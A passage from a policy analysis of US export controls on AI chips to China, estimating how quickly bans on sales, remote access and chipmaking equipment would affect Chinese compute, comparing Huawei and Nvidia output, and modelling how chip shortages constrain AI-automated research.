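so this year's shipments are 1 − 1/*g* of the total. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means that it doubles every nine months. With *g* = 2.5, the last year's shipments are 60% of all the compute ever shipped, and the last two years' shipments are 84%. If owners do retire old chips, the recent share is even higher.

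Other estimates of the growth rate give similar answers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, which would mean that 56% of the stock was added in the last year. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, which would make that share 70%. The higher estimate includes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year.

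These rates describe processing power, which grows faster than the number of chips because each generation is better. For example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but they supplied twice the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. New chips have improved even more at running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. By that measure, the last year's chips supply 78% of capacity, so a country without them would fall behind sooner in running agents than in raw processing power.

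A ban therefore takes effect sooner than the size of the existing stock suggests. If China's supply would otherwise have grown at the world's rate, a complete cut-off would leave it with 40% of the compute it would have had after one year, and 16% after two. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. If China received none of the next year's shipments, its share of the total would drop from 10% to 4%. If it received a fifth of them, its share would rise to 16%, so allowing sales can change the balance as quickly as banning them.

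No real ban stops everything, because China makes some chips itself and smugglers bring in others. If a ban stops a fraction *f* of China's new supply, then after *T* years China has

1 − *f*(1 − *g*^(−*T*))

of the compute that it would otherwise have had. A ban that stops half of the new supply leaves China with 70% after one year and 58% after two, but never with less than 50%. Fast growth brings the loss forward without making it larger than the share of supply that the ban blocks.

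This section compares denial with open sales. Cancelling the existing H200 programme would have a much smaller effect, because Nvidia has shipped so few chips under it. China's supply may also grow more slowly than the world's even without a ban. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, the last year's shipments would make up a third of China's stock, and losing them would have less effect.

A lab can also increase its computing power for a time while its country's stock of AI chips stays the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world has, by taking a larger share of it. A Chinese lab could take over chips that now do other work. Each time it doubled its share of the national stock, it would make up for about nine months of lost growth in supply. But it could double its share only a few times,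 and other users would have to give up their chips.

### Limits on remote access

Ending a lease can affect Chinese AI faster than a sales ban can, because the leased chips are already running. The November 2026 rule gives existing operators only until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, and covers chips that left the United States long ago. A foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts using its installed chips to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule applies even if the current holder took no part in the original purchase, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

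A Chinese lab could thus lose rented compute about three months after the rule took effect, perhaps in the middle of a training run. It could save the partly trained weights, but it would need other chips to continue training. If the lab had not yet started a model, the world would see the effect, a weaker model or none, only after Grunewald's 6 to 18 months of development.

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI compute. Losing all of it would remove that share immediately, while a sales ban that halved China's new supply would take almost nine months to cause a shortfall of the same size.

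The actual loss will probably be smaller and come later. BIS may license some of the leases, and a court could suspend the rule. An operator that already has all the American chips it wants will also worry less about the threat of future export restrictions. The threshold applies to each site separately unless the sites are linked, so a Chinese company might stay under it by renting a little capacity at each of many unlinked sites. That could work for answering users' requests, but hardly for training a large model.

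### Limits on chipmaking equipment

Refusing to sell China a chipmaking machine has no effect on its AI until the machine would have been installed and producing chips. Like any other chips, those would then have taken months to install and use for training. Grunewald expected equipment controls introduced in 2025 to start reducing Chinese chip production in the late 2020s, and to affect AI models one or two years later.

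Grunewald's evidence was an earlier ban, which has kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines since 2019. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. He thought the ban was clearly holding back SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, by 2023, four years later. SMIC uses older machines and prints a single layer of a chip in several passes, which lowers its output and spoils more of its chips.

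Grunewald and Manheim disagreed about how long a new factory takes. Grunewald estimated two to three years in Taiwan and four in Arizona. Manheim noted that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its Arizona plant in May 2020 and took five years to produce the first chips there. He also thought that designing a chip takes longer than the 18 months to two years Grunewald assumed, because Nvidia plans its designs several years ahead. By either man's estimates, a new equipment control would come too late to affect AGI in 2028. Grunewald thought controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably take effect later than controls on finished chips but sooner than those on equipment.

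Older equipment controls still matter even if AGI comes soon. The 2019 equipment ban limits how many chips China can make today to replace the American ones it can't buy, so it makes a sales ban in 2027 more effective. Lifting or tightening the equipment ban now would take years to help or hurt China. Whether China can overcome the ban in the long run matters little to someone who expects AGI in 2028.

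### What Manheim conceded

Grunewald said that controls on chips would begin to work in 2027 and controls on equipment in 2030, and that both dates were early enough to be relevant on short timelines. Grunewald cited the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for AI that codes better than any human was then 2029, and Eli Lifland, whose median was in the early 2030s. Manheim accepted both dates but argued that the 2030 date supported his own case. People with such forecasts, he said, expect the decisive events to be under way by 2030, so controls that only begin to work then would be irrelevant.

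He was right if those forecasts come true on time. But someone whose median is 2031 thinks there is about a 50% chance of a later date. For that person, equipment controls might still take effect in time, although they would be a poor choice as the only policy.

Manheim conceded more about renting. He had assumed that companies could lease the chips they couldn't buy, so a ban on sales would make little difference. Grunewald gave several reasons why leasing is a poor substitute. Large AI developers build their own data centres or sign exclusive deals with cloud companies, for lower costs and more control. Chinese developers can't make such deals with the largest American cloud companies, and Chinese privacy law makes some uses of foreign data centres difficult. Grunewald also argued that Washington could cut off most of the rented compute whenever it wanted, and the November 2026 rule is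 an attempt to do much of that.

Manheim said this had changed his mind substantially, and he added a note to his original argument. He still doubted that policies on where chips are made would matter, but now thought export controls on chips probably would. He had separately come to think the place of manufacture mattered more than he had supposed, because a buyer can't reliably check a finished chip for back doors. He did not concede that denying China chips was wise, and kept calling for clearer reasoning about how such policies relate to timelines and the risks.

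His original claim therefore holds for new equipment controls if AGI is close, and for nearly every policy if AGI is only months away, but not for chip sales or remote access if AGI is two or more years away.

### Which controls could act in time

The delays and the stock arithmetic give a rough idea of how much a sales ban could do by a given date. Suppose the United States cuts off all of China's supply of new chips at the end of 2026, and that Chinese compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that chips take three months to install and that developing a model takes 6 to 18 months once they are running.

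If a ban stops all new supply of chips and AGI arrives one year later, a Chinese lab could still train a rival model with at least 80% of the compute it would have had without the ban. The figure is 32% to 80% after two years, depending on how long the model takes to develop, and 5% to 13% after four. A ban that stops only half of the new supply leaves at least 90% after one year, 66% to 90% after two, and 53% to 56% after four.

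The ban would reduce China's capacity to run models sooner than it would affect the models China trains, because running a model involves no wait for training. After one year, China would have missed nine months of growth in that capacity. It could then run about half as many copies of a given model as it otherwise could, or three-quarters as many if the ban stopped only half of the new supply. So even if AGI arrives in a year, a ban might matter, mostly by limiting how widely China could use AGI in the following months.

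If Grunewald's estimate of a five-year delay is right, equipment controls adopted at the end of 2026 would start to affect Chinese models in about 2031. If AGI is ten years away, all of the controls have time to work, though the effect of limits on sales and remote access would depend on whether China still needs foreign chips by then. The table applies these estimates to controls newly adopted at the end of 2026 and shows whether each could take effect in time. It does not cover whether they would be worth adopting.

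| AGI arrives in | Limits on remote access | Ban on chip sales | New limits on chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Yes, by interrupting training and reducing the capacity to run models | Hardly for training, but somewhat for running models | No |
| Two years | Yes | Yes, but with only part of its eventual effect on training | No |
| Four years | Yes, if China still relies on rented chips | Yes, with most of its eventual effect | Doubtful, because the effect on models would only be about to begin |
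| Ten years | Yes, if China still needs foreign compute | Yes, if China still needs foreign chips | Yes |

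## Whether a shortage of chips holds back Chinese AI

All of these dates rest on the assumption that a Chinese lab with fewer chips ends up with weaker AI, or less of it. The evidence for this is mixed. The United States has several times as much compute as China and adds far more each year, yet the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. If chips matter as much as supporters of denying China chips believe, one might expect a wider gap.

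### How much compute each country has

Nobody publishes a reliable total for China's AI compute. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an early 2026 analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips that Chinese companies have obtained by each route and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| How Chinese users got the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis of the estimate |
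|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Company sales |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation based on reported cases |
| Chinese manufacturers, mainly Huawei | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and chip specifications |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres |
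| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The simulations pick a value for every unknown quantity from a plausible range, repeat this many thousands of times, and record the spread of the results. These results are sensitive to news. Zakaria's median for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

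Nick Corvino, in a companion analysis for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users. He worked independently and got nearly the same total, which is reassuring, but he had to guess at some large quantities, such as Chinese businesses' use of AI models, which he put at about 40% of the American level. A reader of Zakaria's article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that Zakaria places inside China.

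Zakaria uses an Epoch AI estimate that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. The American share of 72%, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, comes to about 14 million. So America has roughly five times as much computing power as China can use, or three to eight times as much across Zakaria's range for China.

Anthropic's figure of 11 to 1 is for a future in which Washington has tightened its controls. Anthropic attributes it to "one study" without explaining the method, but Zakaria's numbers allow a rough check. Without smuggled and rented chips, China would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the ratio would be between 10 and 11 to 1. The figure is therefore a plausible estimate of what strict enforcement could eventually achieve, which is about twice today's advantage.

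### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Anthropic also reports that Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These numbers come from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published after President Trump's H200 announcement. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's chips, taken from its published plans, by the number he expected the company to make.

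Both percentages belong to his high case for Huawei, which assumes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his central case Huawei makes half as many, and its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic quoted the figures less favourable to its argument, but didn't tell readers that they came from the high case.

Epoch AI reached a similar result in September 2026 by a different method. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each supplier and how many chips that memory would support. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, against 5.9 million Nvidia chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore have just under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1% to 2%, which compares Huawei with all American production,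 including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

These ratios show how badly China would fare if it had to rely on Huawei. They overstate the current gap between Chinese and American compute, because Chinese companies have bought, smuggled and rented many foreign chips. Nvidia's annual output is about 25 times Huawei's, but America can use about 5 times as much compute as China.

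### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI puts the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, about four months behind the best models of any kind. This is an imperfect measure of China's position. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, but Anthropic notes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves, so China's actual lag may be shorter. It could also be longer, because developers can tune models to do well on familiar tests.

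The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Hacking is only one skill, but it is among those that worry governments most, and the tasks require a model to do the work rather than answer questions about it.

Both lags measure how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level. They don't show how many users the follower can serve, how much its model costs to run, or whether it could have reached that level without the leader's help.

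### Why a large chip gap can leave a small model gap

A fivefold difference in compute puts a country less far behind than the ratio suggests. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, the rate used in the earlier check on Anthropic's forecast, a country with a fifth of America's compute and no new chips would reach today's American level in about 14 months. If its stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take only about 8 months.

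The lags that Epoch AI and the UK institute measured are shorter than the calculated lag, so the chip gap doesn't explain everything. The difference is not very surprising, because the calculation is crude and the chip ratio between the two countries' leading labs may be smaller than the national one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the large American cloud companies also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and outside customers.

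Smuggled and rented chips have already narrowed the gap. Without them, it would be 10 or 11 to 1, and the same calculation would give a lag of 12 to 20 months instead of 8 to 14. On these assumptions, getting round the controls has saved Chinese labs about four to six months.

There is strong evidence that chips are smuggled into China, but the number is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to lawful buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for undetected cases and for allegations that might be wrong, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell,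 which gives about 700,000.

Trade records are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling has also grown. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up a median of 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total a year later, excluding rented chips.

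Some of the chips that now help Chinese labs were bought legally. Before the October 2023 update to the export controls, Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s, which calculate as fast as the H100. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* therefore attributes DeepSeek's success partly to mistakes in the early controls.

Rented chips may matter even more to the leading labs, because they include the newest chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data so far. A reader objected that this delay hardly matters for training, which seems right, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another but can be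 thousands of kilometres from the researchers. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad are a more likely obstacle. The November 2026 rule on remote access targets this supply, so the amount that Chinese labs rent may soon fall.

Distillation lets a lab use less compute and data of its own. Anthropic quotes an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that Chinese labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a way to avoid building your own supply of training data. Along with Anthropic's own accusations about fraudulent accounts, this is decent evidence that distillation is common, but it doesn't show how much worse Chinese models would be without it.

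A rough calculation suggests that distillation on the scale Anthropic reported could not replace the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, they would total 32 billion tokens, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Distillation could still help a good deal in the later stages, when developers teach the model to reason, write code and use software tools, because a relatively small number of good examples has a large effect there.

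Better algorithms are a weaker explanation than they first appear, because they help China close the gap only if Chinese labs improve faster than American ones or learn more from their rivals than their rivals learn from them. They are the main reason any lab can soon afford to match last year's best model, and Chinese researchers have contributed many of them. But DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so American labs can use it too. And if Anthropic is right that more compute yields better algorithms, American labs should find more of them because they have more compute.

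A follower can match the leader's models with less compute, an advantage that doesn't show up in chip counts. It knows what can be done, and often roughly how, so it can skip many of the experiments that failed for the leader. If the compute required falls fourfold a year, it can also build the same model six months later with half the compute. Nobody seems to have measured the saving from skipped experiments. The evidence for it is mostly that Chinese labs regularly match American models a few months after their release and seldom get there first.

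### What Chinese labs say they lack

According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper of December 2025. Executives at leading Chinese labs have also worried publicly that a lack of compute will leave China further behind. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that a supply of export-controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. The executive dismissed the fear that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

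These executives would like to buy better chips, so they have a reason to complain. But Chinese officials and state media maintain that the controls are futile, and an executive gains little at home by contradicting them. Black-market prices also support the executives' complaints. According to Epoch AI, Chinese buyers pay as much as one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which they would hardly do if they had enough chips.

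American labs also say they are short of compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in *Jensen Huang*, his interview with Nvidia's chief executive, to show how much compute matters to researchers. CNAS (2026) likewise describes chips as scarce for American companies. A lab's complaint about compute therefore shows only that it would do more with more chips, not that it is losing. The premise about compute requires only that the lab would do more.

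Money might limit Chinese AI more than chips do. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. When McGuire wrote, American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected them to spend nine times as much by 2027. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little because they can't get the chips. That is probably part of the reason, given the black-market prices. If Washington lifted every control, China would get more compute, but its companies have so much less revenue that they would run short of money well before China had as much compute as the United States.

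Beijing's conduct is harder to reconcile with a desperate shortage. Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. Yet Beijing has limited the purchases. McGuire regarded its earlier refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips, but Beijing has also restricted the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. It seems willing to let its labs go short to help its chipmakers. Compute can therefore be the binding constraint on the labs without being the government's first concern.

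### Cheap power and older chips

Jensen Huang thinks the shortage hardly matters. In his interview with Patel he argued that AI is a "parallel computing problem", so China can make up for weaker chips by combining four or ten times as many. Older chips waste power, but China has plenty of power and empty data centres. He called chips made at 7 nanometres "essentially Hopper", the generation on which companies had trained most current models, and said that Huawei ships millions of chips and has plenty of memory for them.

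He is right about electricity, at least in that power is not what limits China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs 81,000 H100-equivalents of older Ascend chips, Huawei's AI processors, on 170 megawatts. At that rate, matching the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce in 2026 would take about 48 gigawatts. That is an enormous amount, but China builds power stations so quickly that it could conceivably supply it.

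China could not supply enough chips to use that power, even though cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run. Matching 23 million H100-equivalents would take about 39 million chips at the average performance of Huawei's 2026 output, and Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million. Even ten times that many would provide less than 40% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

The comparison with Hopper also overstates the performance of China's chips. Nvidia's last 7-nanometre chip was the A100, from 2020, one generation before Hopper. Huawei's best chip for 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as the H100, a Hopper chip. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 950DT's predecessor, the 910C, performed 60% as well as an H100 in practice. Huawei's chips are useful, but Nvidia already sells chips several times faster than Hopper.

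Memory is the worst problem. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as it receives data, and the best ones rely on high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an industry analysis from 2025, partly supports Huang. It forecast that Huawei would be able to make millions of chips that year but would run short of high-bandwidth memory the next. Epoch AI finds that this has happened. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and that supply should run out in 2026. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year.

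Huawei has coped by fitting half of this year's chips with slower memory. This version, the 950PR, moves 1.6 terabytes a second, against 4 for the 950DT and 8 for Nvidia's B300. It is reasonably good at reading a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data. It is worse at producing the answer, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every few words. Patel suggested to Huang that the difference in bandwidth could be almost tenfold. The B300 has twice the bandwidth of the 950DT and five times that of the 950PR, but Nvidia's next generation moves 22 terabytes a second.

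Huang's best point is that "Huawei is a networking company," as he told Patel. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best in large systems. Huawei already links 384 chips into one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it plans to link 8,192. Every chip in the 384-chip system can communicate with every other at full speed, but in the larger system data for a distant chip has to pass through shared connections that may be congested. Performance therefore depends heavily on software that keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well this works.

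The available experience with Huawei's software is discouraging. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The software may improve as more Chinese labs use it and report its faults, but those labs still preferred American chips in 2026.

Huang's case is stronger on price than on the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip gives about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters most when running a model, so a Chinese company that could get enough 950DTs might be at little cost disadvantage there. However, *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that a whole American data centre is much more cost-efficient than a Chinese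 one, despite China's cheaper electricity. It also concludes that if China had unlimited access to the H200, the two countries would be extremely close in raw performance.

The empty data centres support Huang less than he thinks. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* traces them to companies and local governments that rushed to buy chips, believing that owning them would guarantee a profit. Many of these buyers had little technical skill, and the chips ended up scattered among poor facilities, some in places with no customers. China added at least a million AI chips in 2024 and had idle chips while its labs were short of good ones. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* makes the same objection to Huang's interview, that a single total for China's compute hides large differences in quality.

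### Training, experiments and copies

A compute shortage does the least damage to a country's best model, because a lab can take chips from less important work to train it. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are enough for a very large training run if someone can gather enough good chips in one place, which is still difficult. The Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. That implies Colossus 2 holds more than a million H100-equivalents.

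Concentrating chips will also get harder. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire, well above the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI found for newly sold chips. If both rates continue, the largest run's share of new supply will rise by about two-thirds every year. The country with less compute will be the first that can't spare enough. Today's lag of four to seven months is therefore a poor guide to the lag in 2028, particularly if the controls on smuggling and renting begin to work.

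A chip shortage has a larger effect on the number of experiments. Before a large run, researchers try out many ideas on smaller models, and with a fifth of the chips they can try about a fifth as many ideas of the same size. This has hurt Chinese labs less than it might have because they can read American research, study American products and distil American models, so in effect they benefit from experiments run on American chips. If American companies published less and stopped most distillation, Chinese labs would have to do more of this work themselves, and the shortage would show more clearly in their models. The loss would be greater still if AI systems began to do the research, since running them would also take chips.

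Compute most directly limits how many copies of a model a company can run at once. Distilling a rival's model doesn't add computing capacity, and rivals' discoveries help only if they reduce the compute a model needs to run. Patel told Huang that a million AI hackers would be far more dangerous than a thousand, which is much the same point Wildeford made about agents.

For this purpose, though, H100-equivalents understate China's capacity because they undervalue the H20. Chinese companies lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million, and America's advantage would shrink from 5:1 to about 3.5:1. America could still run more than three copies of a given model for every copy China ran.

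## Whether chips still limit progress once AI does AI research

Many people with short timelines expect recursive self-improvement, with AI doing the research that produces better AI. This could make chips matter less or more. If progress came mostly from better software, Chinese labs might advance quickly on the chips they already had, even if the US refused to sell them more. But AI researchers run on chips, so a country with more chips could run more AI researchers.

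AI already does part of this research. By Anthropic's own measurements, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). An OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August.

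### Chips and researchers in one formula

Economists who study the question usually start from a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs:

*Y* = [*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is the amount of research done, *K* is research compute (the compute used for experiments), and *L* is research labour. The number *a* sets the weight of compute, and *r* sets how easily labour can replace it. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, *s* = 1/(1 − *r*), instead of *r*. If *s* is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If *s* is below 1, output has a ceiling that extra labour cannot raise.

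Suppose *a* = 0.5 and *K* = 1, so that *Y* = 1 when *L* = 1. With *s* = 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 2*L*/(*L* + 1), so unlimited labour at most doubles output. With *s* = 2, *r* is 0.5 and *Y* = (0.5 + 0.5√*L*)². A hundredfold rise in labour then raises output about thirtyfold.

| Research labour (*L*) | Output if *s* = 0.5 | Output if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
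| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

The value of *s* matters to a country with few chips even while people do all the research. Suppose its research compute is a fifth of its rival's, so *K* = 0.2. If *s* is 2, it can match its rival's output by employing 2.4 times as many researchers. If *s* is 0.5, its output can never exceed 0.4 of its rival's, however many researchers it employs.

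### AI researchers need chips too

People don't run on chips, so while they do the research, a shortage of chips reduces only *K*. AI researchers are different. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research labour as

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*ᵢ / *c*

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *A* is the efficiency of the software, *K*ᵢ is the compute available for running AI, and *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs when *A* is 1. Once AI does nearly all the work, *H* hardly counts and labour is proportional to chips.

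When AI does the research, a country that loses half its chips loses half its AI researchers as well as half its compute for experiments. This halves its output whatever *s* is, because the formula has constant returns to scale. With *s* = 2 and *L* = 100, output falls from about 30 to 15. Software progress can seem to escape chip denial because halving only the compute for experiments lowers output only to 29. Moving chips between experiments and AI researchers doesn't close the gap with a rival that has twice as many chips, because the rival can divide its chips in the same proportions.

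Whether half as much research means half as much progress is another matter. Whitfill and Wu assume that software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* × *Y*^*λ*

where *θ* is a constant and *φ* reflects whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, *λ* is 1, and otherwise it is lower. Suppose that two countries start with the same software, let AI do nearly all the research and learn nothing from each other. A country with a fraction *k* of its rival's compute then needs 1/*k*^*λ* times as long to make the same progress. With a fifth of the compute, roughly China's position today, it needs five times as long if *λ* is 1, and 2.2 times as long if *λ* is 0.5. If the United States took one year, China would finish four years later in the first case and about 15 months later in the second.

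Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. A Chinese lab with a fifth as many chips could still run hundreds of thousands, and the next few million might add less than their number suggests because they could duplicate a lot of each other's work.

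The calculation also assumes that Chinese labs can't copy American software, and the result changes greatly if they can. Research organisation Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) in less than a year, without more hardware. At that pace, software makes up for a fivefold shortage of chips in about seven weeks. If Chinese labs got every American improvement immediately, their models would therefore be only about seven weeks behind in capability, though the labs could run only a fifth as many copies. Rapid software progress makes theft more damaging, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that security should come before chip controls.

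Stolen software might be less useful to a country that is short of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that better methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. By one estimate, efficiency in the first stage of training has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this effect, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is software quality and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better software adds nothing, and a country with a fifth of its rival's training compute can reach only a twenty-fifth of its rival's maximum capability. The real effect is surely weaker. Labs may also have found methods that suit large runs because they kept building larger ones, and a lab short of chips would have good reason to look for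 methods that suit smaller runs.

### How much AI research depends on experiments

If research depends heavily on experiments, a software explosion might never start. Forethought starts from an estimate of *s* = 0.7 that Epoch AI borrowed from American manufacturing, where the inputs are workers and machinery. Forethought rounds this to *r* = −0.4 and takes *a* to be 0.5. With those figures, unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Other economic estimates of *r* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

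Forethought doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. And an AI lab can save compute in ways a factory can't, such as stopping unpromising experiments early or learning from smaller ones. Forethought concludes that *r* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or more, so it would hardly matter until late in an explosion. It puts the chance of an explosion at 10% to 40%. These figures are judgements, informed partly by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note.

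Forethought also argues that the relevant input is the number of experiments, which grows as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can test twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, and the ceiling disappears even if *s* is low. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that labs can't run more of these because the largest runs are growing too. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress did not slow down. Forethought gives even more weight to the argument that labs have several ways to improve AI without compute-heavy experiments, and need only one to work.

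Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *s* directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. To estimate this response, they regressed compute per employee on the ratio of pay to the price of compute, both in logarithms. The slope is their estimate of *s*.

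The estimate was 2.58, well above 1. But when Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. A software explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers could have set it off on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

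Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore follows from this assumption, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their ratio also looks doubtful for 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if it were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

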